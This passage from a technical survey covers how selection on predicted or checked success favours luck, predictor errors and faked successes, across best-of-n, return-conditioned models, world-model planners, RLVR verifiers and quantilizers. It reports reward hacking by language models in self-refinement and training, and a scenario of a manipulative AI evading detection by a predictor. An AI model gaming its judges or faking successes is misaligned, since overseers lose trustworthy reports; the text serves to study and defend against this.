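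Their new benchmark runs each kernel on varied inputs and initial settings, because the old one used a single input configuration per task. They also added three language-model evaluators, each of which checks the code for a different kind of error before the system runs it. On small test sets, the evaluators were right 73% to 82% of the time. That is accurate enough to be useful for discarding bad kernels without running them, but the result still depends on the tests that follow.

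## Luck and prediction error in selected forecasts

When a user samples a plan, the sample contains both the actions and the chance events that follow them. Keeping a sample because it ends well selects for both. The user can repeat the actions, but the chance events may turn out differently, so the success may not happen again. It still counts towards g, because it was genuine in the sample.

This kind of luck matters only if the user acts on the sample. A valid proof that a predicted mathematician stumbles on is still valid when the user reads it, but copying a predicted gambler's winning roulette bets won't help the user win.

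A plan can also disappoint because the predictor was wrong about it, and selection favours such plans too.

### How much of a success was luck

Let p be the probability that a plan works. A filter for success keeps a plan with probability proportional to p, so the plans it keeps work with probability

(average of p²) / (average of p).

Plans selected by filtering succeed in reality at least as often, on average, as plans chosen at random, so filtering helps, but it can help much less than the samples suggest. Suppose 1% of plans work 90% of the time and the rest work 5% of the time. A random plan then works 5.9% of the time. Every sample that passes the filter shows a success, but only 15% of these samples come from the reliable plans, and the selected plans work only 18% of the time in reality.

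To check whether a plan succeeded by luck, the user can keep the plan fixed and resample the chance events. If the user requires success in three independent samples of the same plan, 98% of the plans that pass are reliable.

Better prediction does not help here. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) analyses systems that simulate an action's result before choosing. It assumes that simulated events are independent of the real outcome, given what the system knows, and notes that this holds for a model of any size.

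### Models asked for a high score

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied selection for luck in return-conditioned models. The return is the total reward in an episode, such as the final score of a game. The model learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action, given the current situation and the return that followed. The user then enters a high return and carries out the actions the model predicts. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer (2021). *RvS* (2021) put return conditioning and related methods into one framework.

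Asking for a high return is an observation conditional. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the result with Bayes' rule:

new probability of an action = old probability × P(return | action) / P(return).

An action therefore becomes more likely if it often came before the requested return, even if it usually leads to something much worse.

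Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a gambling task. The recorded agent chooses each of three actions a third of the time. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses heavily the other half, averaging −2.5. Among the episodes that paid 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took this gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 copies those proportions and averages −0.17, however much data it has, whereas always taking the safe action would earn 1.

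A target set too high can select for luck alone. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, with illustrative numbers added, one action always yields a reward of 0.99, while another yields 1 once in a hundred tries and otherwise nothing. Only the second action ever yields 1, so a model asked for a reward of 1 always chooses it and averages 0.01. Asking for 0.99 would make the model choose the first action instead.

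A better target does not always exist. Suppose a good action succeeds 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time, but the recorded agent chose the good action only 1% of the time. The recorded successes then come equally from both actions. A model asked for success succeeds half the time, compared with about 2% for the recorded agent and 99% for an agent that always chooses the good action.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the achieved return falls short of the requested one by at most

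ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

Here ε is the largest probability, at any step, that the environment departs from its usual response, and α is the probability that a recorded episode reaches the requested return. H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The model must also reduce its target as rewards come in. With 10 steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2. If only 1% of episodes reach the target, the bound rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is 10. In a deterministic environment, ε and the shortfall are both zero. Even then, a model may need exponentially more data as episodes get longer, because episodes with high returns can be extremely rare.

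Paster and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned model can reliably reach a goal only if conditioning on that goal leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. Winning a gamble fails this test, because the gamble always pays off in the episodes that contain a win.

Their remedy, ESPER, sorts recorded episodes into clusters. Its training favours labels that help predict the agent's actions and penalises labels that help predict how the environment responds. A label can therefore record that the agent gambled, but not that it won. ESPER then replaces each episode's return with the average for its cluster and trains a model on those averages.

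In the gambling task, the Decision Transformer's best average was −0.02, while ESPER reached the maximum of 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the Decision Transformer won 57% of the time and ESPER 81%. Training the return-conditioned model on all 5 million steps instead of 5% of them did not improve it. ESPER depends on a reasonably good model of the environment, and its training can be unstable. Someone who can resample a predictor can get the same kind of average more simply by running each plan many times.

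Researchers continued to use return conditioning. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) seeks guaranteed improvements to the method, and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to pursue several objectives at once by setting a target for each.

### Luck among robot actions

Luck also affects attempts to measure what selection could achieve. In simulated kitchen tasks, Yuan and colleagues found a gap of about 10 percentage points between choosing an action at random and choosing the one with the best real result. But they ran each candidate only once, so some of the best results may have been due to luck in what happened after the action.

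Selecting an action because it succeeded once can greatly overstate how reliable it is. If sixteen actions each work half the time, independently, trying each one once will almost certainly produce at least one success. Picking a successful action then appears to raise the success rate from 50% to 100%, but that action still has only a 50% chance of working on the next run.

In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several runs per candidate. They restored the simulator to exactly the same state, executed each of 16 candidates, and let the robot's usual policy finish the task with different random seeds. Choosing the best result from single runs raised success from 46.1% to 58.3%. But when they chose a candidate using three runs and scored it on a separate run, only 9% of the apparent gain remained. The candidates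 were nearly identical, typically leaving the robot's hand within a few millimetres of the same place.

Three runs is a small sample, so 9% probably understates what a perfect selector could achieve. Gao, Cao and colleagues used 17 runs per candidate on another benchmark and estimated that 24% to 52% of the same model's apparent gain was repeatable.

Selection worked better when the candidates really differed. When the researchers shifted the planned movement by roughly 2 to 10 centimetres in different directions, 67% to 95% of the apparent gain remained on fresh runs. The largest shifts made the average candidate 7 to 14 points worse than the original action, so the benefit depended on choosing the right one.

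### How a planner finds a model's errors

A planner proposes many sequences of actions, runs each through a learned world model and scores the predicted results. It then carries out the highest-scoring sequence, or only its first few steps before planning again.

As in the optimizer's curse, the top-ranked plan tends to be one that the model overrates. A planner that searches freely makes this worse because it can move towards actions whose outcomes the model predicts badly. World models tend to err most where they have little training data. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model on 427 hours of data from 210 tasks and found that measures of data coverage accurately predicted where it would fail.

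In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube, and one world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. A better search could not have corrected this error, so the researchers ran the planner, trained the world model on the resulting failures, and retrained the planner. On harder tasks, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with that world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another.

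Some mistakes of this kind are almost unavoidable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. If the planner can choose any policy, including ones that change over time, such a pair exists unless the model's ranking of all policies matches the real one exactly or the model scores them all equally. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a weaker guarantee holds. The theorem does not show that a planner will find the misranked pair, or that the mistake will do much harm.

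In practice, more search often helps. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) tested two released models and found that a wider search using the same score raised real success. Replanning from new observations raised success further, from 77.1% to 91.0% on a maze task. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that looked thirty steps ahead succeeded in 36% of episodes when it received only the first observation, and in 52% when it observed the real result after each step and replanned.

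### Penalising uncertainty

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded data, faces this problem in an acute form because the learner cannot test its plans. Xu and colleagues list several established responses, including restricting the choice of actions to those the data support and penalising uncertainty. A simple form of the penalty is

adjusted value = predicted value − λ × uncertainty,

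where λ sets how cautious the planner is. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models on the same data and measure how much they disagree. Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted value of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.05, while an unusual plan has a predicted value of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.30. With λ = 1, the adjusted values are 0.75 and 0.65, so the planner chooses the familiar plan.

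Keeping the search close to recorded behaviour has a similar effect. *Back on Track* (2026) samples candidate actions around those of the robot's existing policy, and reports that this reduces but does not eliminate the exploitation of model errors. Other planners limit how far ahead the model predicts.

A penalty based on disagreement fails when all the models make the same mistake, which can easily happen if their shared data contain few failures. *MiraBench* compared a 2-billion-parameter world model before and after further training on successful demonstrations. The model's completion rate on normal instructions rose from 14% to 92%, but it correctly predicted failure for only 23.1% of failing actions, down from 48.7%. Several copies trained this way might well all predict that a failing action would succeed.

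Making predictions more pessimistic is not enough to distinguish successes from failures. On one set of robot tasks, Xu and colleagues found that one model gave high values to only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave low values to more than 99% of successes and was no better than chance at telling the two apart.

### Predicted and real success without selection

Several recent studies report close agreement between predicted and real success rates. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight robot policies. The model ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so world models are not always optimistic. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six policies in 90 matched sessions each and found a correlation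 of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. *PlayWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88.

Predicted success can correlate with actual success and still be biased. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted success with a simulator's results in 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. A baseline model showed the robot completing tasks after failed grasps, and its predicted success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average. The improved model reduced this error to 7.1 points, with almost no overall bias. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on a real robot, by 9 to 31 points. When the two outcomes of an episode differed, the simulated attempt succeeded 57 times and the real attempt 10 times.

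These comparisons average over the actions a policy normally takes. A user who ranks actions by predicted success relies on the model's highest predictions, which may be much less accurate.

### Choosing by predicted success

The clearest reported benefit of best-of-n comes from *Cosmos Policy* (2026), which tested it on a real two-armed robot. The original model, trained only on demonstrations, could miss errors such as the robot losing its grip on the slider of a plastic bag. The researchers trained it further on 648 recorded attempts, then used it to predict the result of each candidate action, combining fifteen value predictions per candidate to reduce noise in the scores. On two difficult tasks, choosing the action with the best predicted result raised the average completion score by 12.5 points.

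Other results are weaker. Yuan and colleagues tested 17 ways of choosing among four candidates in 24 simulated kitchen tasks. The robot succeeded 65.9% of the time without selection and 66.8% with selection by the model's own value estimate, a difference small enough to be chance. The other 16 methods gave between 64.3% and 66.7%.

The figures from Xu and colleagues help to explain why such selection can fail. Before training on verified failures, the model gave success-like values to about 80% of failing actions but only 69% of successful ones, so keeping only the actions with those values would have slightly lowered the success rate. After the training, it gave such values to 62% of successful actions and 30% of failing ones. Filtering on them would raise the success rate of a batch from 50% to about 67%. Even so, Xu and colleagues found no statistically established benefit from best-of-n.

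The predicted images may contain more useful information than the scores. Gao, Cao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the world model's internal representation of the imagined future to predict which candidates would work. It did about as well as one that used the real future. The world model's own value estimate separated easy situations from hard ones but was almost useless for comparing actions in the same situation. This suggests that Yuan and colleagues' poor results came at least partly from the scoring.

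Gao, Cao and colleagues used this finding to build a selector that departs from the robot's default action only when it predicts that the action will fail. The success rate rose from 76.9% to 81.6% on tasks the selector had trained on, and from 62.6% to 69.8% on new tasks. Random departures at the same moments made results worse.

### Telling luck, errors and fakes apart

Luck, predictor errors and faked records respond differently to further checks.

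| Check | Lucky success | Predictor error | Faked success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample the same plan again | Usually fails | May look successful again | Looks successful again |
| Use a more accurate predictor | Remains | Becomes rarer | Remains, and may become more common |
| Carry out the plan and look at the record | Usually shows failure | Shows failure | Shows success |
| Carry out the plan and check the outcome in a way the fake cannot affect | Usually shows failure | Shows failure | Shows failure |

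The table assumes that a fake works every time. If a thief sometimes fails to put up the screen, repeated samples will expose some of the thefts but will also favour plans with a reliable thief.

Suppose a predictor generates 10,000 plans. Of these, 100 work 90% of the time, 10 always produce a faked success, 100 never work but always look successful because the predictor is wrong about them, and the remaining 9,790 work 1% of the time. If the user samples each plan once, about 298 look successful, and 3.4% of those are fakes. Sampling each plan three times and keeping only those that succeed every time removes almost all the lucky plans and leaves about 183, of which 5.5% are fakes. With an error-free predictor, the same test would leave about 83, of which 12% would be fakes.

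All 10 fakes survive both improvements, and their share rises because the other failures have gone.

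## Selecting in repeated rounds

One round of best-of-10 makes a fake at most ten times as likely. But users often select more than once. They may train a model on the samples they kept and then select from the new model, or put the samples that pass one check through another. Several mild rounds can add up to very strong selection.

### Training on the winners

Suppose a user repeatedly draws n samples and keeps the highest-scoring one, then trains a new model that reproduces the distribution of these winners exactly. Let F(s) again be the probability that a draw from the original model scores no higher than s. The best of n draws scores no higher than s only if all n draws do, which has probability F(s)^n. A single draw from the new model therefore scores no higher than s with probability F(s)^n, and the best of n draws from it does so with probability (F(s)^n)^n, which is F(s)^(n²). After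 T rounds with the same ranking, the exponent is n^T, so

T rounds of best-of-n = one round of best-of-n^T.

Sessa and colleagues built their training method on this result. Six rounds of best-of-10 equal best-of-1,000,000, although the user never compares more than ten samples at a time. The table shows the case of a fake that has a base probability of 1 in 100,000 and outscores everything else.

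| Rounds of best-of-10 | Equivalent n | KL divergence (at most) | Chance of selecting the fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 nats | 0.01% |
| 2 | 100 | 3.6 nats | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 1.0% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 8.2 nats | 9.5% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10.5 nats | 63% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 12.8 nats | over 99.9% |

After two rounds, someone who inspects 100 winners has only about a 10% chance of seeing a fake, but three rounds later most winners are fakes.

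Each round of best-of-10 adds about 2.3 nats, so five rounds exceed 10 nats. A single round would need around 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats.

Sessa and colleagues prefer many rounds with a small n, such as 2, because a large n takes a lot of compute, is hard to choose in advance and eventually over-optimizes the reward. Enough small rounds also over-optimize it, since twenty rounds of best-of-2 equal one round of best-of-1,048,576. The rounds can also be hard to count. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes a version that updates the reference model gradually, as a moving average, so there is no clear boundary between rounds.

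Real training reproduces the winners only approximately. In the example, one first-round winner in 10,000 is a fake, so a training set of 2,500 winners has a 22% chance of containing at least one. A model that learned only to copy its examples would usually lose the fake at this point, but one that learned what generally raises the score could produce the fake sooner than the formula predicts. The ranking can also change between rounds. If the user brings in a new evaluator that the fake does not fool, later rounds will select against the fake.

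Pass-or-fail filtering does not compound in this way. If a new model reproduces the passing samples exactly, all its samples pass the same test, so a second round removes nothing and the fake share stays at f/(g + f).

### Retraining on the images people pick

Some models train on selected samples without anyone planning it. The image generator Midjourney offers four images for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects only the enlarged images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a model retrains repeatedly on such picks.

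They assume that a user sees K samples and picks one, with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the sample's reward. The user is then about 2.7 times as likely to pick a sample as another whose reward is one point lower. If the next model learns only from the picks, each round multiplies any sample's probability by less than K, so T rounds multiply it by less than K^T. The cap on a quantilizer compounds in the same way under repeated quantilizing. With four images per choice, a fake that starts at 1 in 100,000 needs at least eight rounds to make up half of the output.

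Ferbach and colleagues prove that this loop converges to the highest reward level to which the original model gave some probability. Samples at that level keep their original proportions relative to one another, because the multiplier depends only on the reward. If genuine and faked successes can both earn the top reward, the final share of fakes is the same as if the original model's samples had been filtered for that reward. If only fakes can earn it, they eventually make up all of the output, however rare they were at first.

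The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 and retrained the model. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it assigned. The mix of classes still became more and more unequal, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Selection can likewise favour fakes even when nobody rewards faking itself, as long as fakes tend to score a little higher.

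Adding unselected data to each round can stop the compounding. Let w be the fraction of the training data that users picked, with the rest coming from the original distribution. Rewritten in terms of w, the bound that Ferbach and colleagues prove is that no sample's probability ever exceeds

(1 − w) / (1 − wK)

times its original value, for any number of rounds, if w is less than 1/K. With four images per choice, the limit is 1.5 times if picks make up 10% of the data and 4 times if they make up 20%. At 25% or more, the theorem gives no limit. It may be cautious, though. When selected images made up a third of the data in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the classes stayed roughly equal, although the theorem allows that proportion only for choices between two images.

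These results assume users' preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model. Drifting preferences then become a risk alongside the loss of diversity, and reference data again acts as a stabiliser.

### Several checks in a row

A user can also select repeatedly without any retraining, by putting the same samples through one check after another. Each check multiplies the odds of fake to genuine by

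(pass rate of fakes) / (pass rate of genuine successes).

Suppose there is one fake for every 100 genuine successes, and each check passes 95% of the fakes and 70% of the genuine successes. This could happen if the checks are noisy and a forger has designed the fakes to pass them. Each check then multiplies the ratio of fakes to genuine successes by about 1.36.

| Checks passed | Genuine successes left | Fakes left | Fake share |
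|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 16,807 | 774 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 2,825 | 599 | 17% |
| 15 | 475 | 463 | 49% |
| 20 | 80 | 358 | 82% |

This is how the Roman pot in Gunn and colleagues' example came to look contaminated after too many positive tests. More checks help if genuine successes pass them more often than fakes do. If fakes pass each check 40% of the time and genuine successes pass 95% of the time, five checks lower the odds of a fake from 1:100 to about 1:7,600.

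The pass rates for each check have to be those of the samples that survived the earlier checks, which can differ from the rates in the whole population. Suppose half of the fakes pass every check and the other half fail every check, while genuine successes pass each one 90% of the time, independently. The first check nearly halves the odds of a fake. Every later check raises them by 11%, because the remaining fakes always pass. After seven checks, the odds of a fake are higher than at the start. A user who measured pass rates only on the first check would expect seven checks to cut the odds about sixtyfold.

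Repeating a deterministic check changes nothing, since every sample that passed once will pass again. Repeating a check can change the odds only if its result varies from run to run, as a language-model judge's verdict may.

### One simulation or several

Conditions on a predictor multiply the odds of a manipulated world in the same way. In Lucassen and Hubinger's model, a condition with natural probability x multiplies them by 1/x, because a manipulator always meets the condition. They ask whether someone who needs two improbable results should request both in one simulation or each in a separate one.

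Suppose the predictor gives a natural world a prior probability of 0.99, and each of two independent steps would succeed naturally with probability 0.1. The odds of manipulation start at 1 to 99. Requiring both steps to succeed in one simulation multiplies those odds by 100, so the result is natural about 50% of the time. Requiring only one step per simulation multiplies them by 10, so each simulation is natural 91% of the time, and two separate simulations are both natural 82% of the time.

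The table compares this case with the one in the post, where the first step is easy. It also covers carrying out steps in the real world. A plan counts as successful if every simulation is natural and every real step works.

| Approach | Steps of 0.9 and 0.1 | Steps of 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate both steps together | 90% | 50% |
| Simulate each step separately | 90% | 82% |
| Carry out the first step, simulate the second | 82% | 9.1% |
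| Simulate the first step, carry out the second | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Carry out both steps | 9.0% | 1.0% |

Lucassen and Hubinger point out that simulating both steps together is always better than simulating one and carrying out the other. Their formulas also imply that separating the simulations helps if the two steps' probabilities and the prior odds of manipulation add up to less than 1, as they nearly always do when both steps are unlikely. In the post's example, the sum is 1.01, so separating the simulations makes practically no difference.

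The calculation treats the two simulations as independent. Lucassen and Hubinger note that the simulations may be correlated from the user's point of view, because the user does not know what probability the predictor assigns to manipulation. A natural result in the first simulation would then make a natural result in the second more likely, which helps the user. A manipulative AI could weaken this correlation by leaving no trace on the internet, which would keep the predictor uncertain about whether the AI exists.

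Separate simulations help only if each can start without the results of the others. Suppose the second step builds on the first, so the user writes the first result into the second prompt as something that researchers already have. The predictor must then infer how they got it, and the probability of getting it naturally was only 0.1. The second simulation is therefore conditioned on both results and is natural only 50% of the time. The first simulation could also have been manipulated, so the chance that both are natural is 45%, slightly worse than simulating the steps together. A third simulation that started from both earlier results would be natural only 9% of the time. Lucassen and Hubinger list this as an open problem, since the starting point quickly becomes less probable as the work accumulates.

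Asking for all the work in one long simulation is also risky, because a longer predicted history leaves more time for a misaligned AI to appear in it. One proposal is to give each simulation as much work as it can finish before that risk becomes substantial.

### Revising against the same judge

Language models often improve a text in rounds, with one copy of the model judging and another rewriting. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay against a rubric and suggested changes, and the writer revised it. GPT-3.5 was both judge and writer in one set of runs, and GPT-4 was both in another. Three human annotators scored each version using the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same run.

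With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and stayed high, while the annotators' scores were much lower and fell in the last round. Both sets of scores improved steadily only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the annotators' scores levelled off after one round or got worse.

A fresh copy of the judge that saw only the current essay gave scores close to the human ones, so using GPT-3.5 as a judge does not by itself explain the inflated scores. The inflation appeared when the judge and author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three shared rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared context leads both copies to misread the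 rubric in the same way.

The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and annotators also thought its later essays improved. Both models are now old and the set of essays was small, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. The experiment also did not select among several samples, because the author wrote one new version per round. But scoring the final version with a judge that has not seen the earlier ones takes little work, and it would have exposed the problem in this experiment.

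In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues argue that tests on fixed datasets miss such effects because the feedback changes what the model does. In one experiment, a model revised tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic.

### Training on answers that pass

Developers commonly sample several of a model's answers to each mathematics or programming problem, check them automatically and train the model to prefer those that pass. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) examine how the number of attempts affects what the model learns. On any one problem, the share of passing answers that are wrong does not depend on the number of attempts. But if a single attempt passes 2% of the time, the problem yields a passing answer 4% of the time with two attempts and 28% of the time with 16. Rao and colleagues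 call large-scale sampling a "probability amplifier" because it brings such hard problems into the training set. Passing answers to these problems are more often wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern when they resampled code.

Human experts checked a sample of the passing solutions and judged 28% to be false successes when the problem had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language-model judges also found more errors on the harder problems, but far fewer overall than the experts did. In the hardest group, they rejected only 24% and 13% of the passing solutions.

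The effect on the trained model is less clear. With 16 attempts per problem, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 21.5% after the first round of training to 20.7% after the fourth, while training with two attempts ended at 21.7%. Qwen3-4B, however, scored 57.8% with 16 attempts and 56.7% with two. When Rao and colleagues always trained Llama on 5,000 pairs of answers, its accuracy was between 21.3% and 21.4% for any number of attempts from 2 to 16.

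In another test, Rao and colleagues replaced the correct answer to 20% of the problems with "0". With 16 attempts, the model found a solution that matched the false answer 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% for two attempts. Yet after four rounds, its accuracy was 19.1% with 16 attempts and 12.7% with two. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to a shortage of useful training examples. Their method makes two attempts and, if both fail, has the model correct one of them using the known answer. It then checks that the corrected reasoning leads to that answer when the answer is not shown. This method matched false answers 4.9% of the time and reached 20.4% accuracy.

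Repeated training can raise the share of false successes even on a single problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Exact filtering would preserve the ratio of correct answers to accepted wrong ones, but reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, which can change that ratio even though both kinds of answer earn the same reward.

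The simplest case is a model with three possible answers, one correct, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected, each with its own adjustable score. If G and H are the current probabilities of the correct answer and the false success, the logarithm of H/G changes at the rate

(1 − G − H) × (H − G).

Training therefore makes the more common kind of accepted answer even more common relative to the other. If the model starts at G = 40% and H = 10%, false successes become rarer relative to correct answers. If those percentages are swapped, false successes become relatively more common.

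In a larger model, the answers share parameters. Let c, h and r be the average directions in which the parameters would have to move to make correct answers, false successes and rejected answers more likely, and let q be the share of false successes among accepted answers. Moya and colleagues prove that q grows exactly when

(h − c) · (c − r) + q × |h − c|² > 0.

The first term is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours false successes over correct answers. When it is negative, it holds false successes back. The second term is never negative and grows with q if the directions stay the same, so false successes can reinforce their own growth.

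In simulations with a simple model, the effect of training depended on what share of the accepted answers were false successes at the start. At 50%, correctness fell throughout training. At 30%, it rose and then fell. At 10%, acceptance and correctness both kept rising. An imperfect verifier can thus be good enough for training if false successes are rare at the start.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had those two right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying it earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% false successes and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts,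 but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows that false successes can come to make up nearly all of the accepted answers. It doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers planted the shortcut and taught the model to use it.

Moya and colleagues prove that training produces the same verifier record whether all accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, so a monitor that sees only this record cannot tell the two cases apart. To correct the problem, they audit some accepted answers and lower the probability of those that are wrong. They remove the part of this correction that would directly slow the growth in acceptance, so that the probability taken from these answers goes to correct ones. The language model reached 97.2% correctness when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

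## Quantilizers and the limit they put on selection

A quantilizer limits how far selection can favour the highest-scoring samples, which may be fakes. It ranks samples by score, as best-of-n does, but picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in a 2016 paper. In Taylor's version, the score is expected utility, and the base distribution might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. MIRI's *New paper* describes the resulting quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. At q = 100%, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions that have some base probability.

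### The guarantee and its proof

Let D(s) be the base probability of a sample s, and Q(s) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Q(s) is D(s)/q if s ranks within the top fraction q, and zero if it ranks below. A sample that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over, which is never more than D(s)/q. Therefore:

Q(s) ≤ D(s)/q for every sample s,

and so, for any cost c(s) that is never negative, Σ Q(s) × c(s) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(s) × c(s).

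The second line multiplies both sides of the first by the cost of s and sums over all samples. A 1% quantilizer makes each outcome at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so its expected cost is at most 100 times as high. If acting on a random sample does $5 of damage on average, acting on the quantilizer's pick does at most $500 on average. This bound holds even if the user doesn't know which samples are costly or why.

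Taylor also proved that no other procedure with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If a procedure made some sample more than 1/q times likelier, and that sample happened to carry all of the cost, the expected cost would rise by a factor of more than 1/q, which breaks the guarantee. Each sample's probability is therefore capped at D(s)/q. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score under these caps because it fills them from the top-ranked sample downwards until the probabilities add up to 1.

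The guarantee separates a quantilizer from a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough. Taylor and colleagues (2016), in a research agenda for AI alignment, give the example of a system that has to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability. The first plan a satisficer considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and it would accept that plan. A quantilizer could pick the same plan, but at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does.

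To approximate a quantilizer, a user can draw N samples from the predictor and pick one at random from the best m. If the predictor produces a sample s with probability D(s), then on average N × D(s) of the draws are copies of s. The user picks each draw with probability at most 1/m, so the probability of picking s is at most N/m times D(s). For example, picking from the best 100 of 10,000 samples makes no sample more than 100 times as likely as it was under the predictor.

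### A quantilizer and best-of-100

Suppose again that 0.1% of samples are faked successes (f) and 1% are genuine ones (g). A quantilizer with q = 1% selects a fake at most f/q = 10% of the time, whatever the score is. It reaches this limit in the worst case, where every fake outscores every genuine success, because the top 1% of samples then contains all of the fakes and nine-tenths of the genuine successes. The other 90% of its selections are genuine successes.

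Best-of-100 has the same cap, but in the same worst case it selects a fake 9.5% of the time and a genuine success only 57.4% of the time. Its multiplier falls from 100 for the top-ranked sample to 37 at the edge of the top 1%, while the quantilizer's stays at 100. Best-of-100 therefore favours the fakes over the genuine successes ranked just below them, and more than a third of its picks fall outside the top 1%. Of its picks that look successful, 14% are fakes, compared with 10% for the quantilizer.

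A pass-or-fail filter is a quantilizer with q equal to the pass rate, but the pass rate falls when the goal gets harder, whereas a quantilizer's user fixes q in advance. If only 0.01% of samples are genuine successes and 0.1% are still fakes, 90.9% of the samples that pass the filter are fakes. A 1% quantilizer would still select a fake at most 10% of the time, but it would select a genuine success at most 1% of the time, and at least 89% of its picks would be visible failures.

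The guarantee covers only a single pick. If a user discards visible failures and quantilizes again until something looks successful, they are filtering again, and about 91% of the results they keep will be fakes.

### Which values of q are useful

Whatever the score, a quantilizer selects a fake with probability at most f/q and a genuine success with probability at most g/q. So q must be much larger than f to keep fakes rare, but no larger than about g if the quantilizer is to succeed often. The table shows the worst case for g = 1% and f = 0.1%.

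| q | Largest increase in any probability | Fake | Genuine success | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| 2% | 50 times | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| 1% | 100 times | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 200 times | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 500 times | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 100% | 0% | 0% |

No value of q gives both a fake at most 1% of the time and a genuine success at least half the time, because the first requires q to be at least 10% and the second requires it to be at most 2%. In general, a user who will tolerate a fake with probability a, and wants a genuine success with probability b, needs

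f/a ≤ q ≤ g/b.

Such a q exists only if g/f is at least b/a. For a = 1% and b = 50%, genuine successes must be at least 50 times as common as fakes. If f were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, any q between 0.1% and 2% would work.

When genuine successes are that common, a good pass-or-fail test would also keep fakes rare. The cap helps most when the user has only a score to rank by, because the very highest-scoring samples could be fakes, and stricter selection would favour them. The cap also protects a user who has overestimated g.

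Taylor and colleagues see the choice of base distribution as the main problem. A random action from the top 1% has to be likely to solve the task, while a random action from the whole distribution has to be safe. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing AI systems from exploiting flawed rewards, likewise finds it difficult to choose the right quantile and the right distribution. It adds that the strength of any such limit is hard to judge if the overseer cannot detect the exploit when it happens. That is the situation with faked records, because a user who cannot recognise fakes cannot estimate f. (Users who can check some outcomes can tune q on data, which the next section covers.)

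### Agents with corrupted rewards

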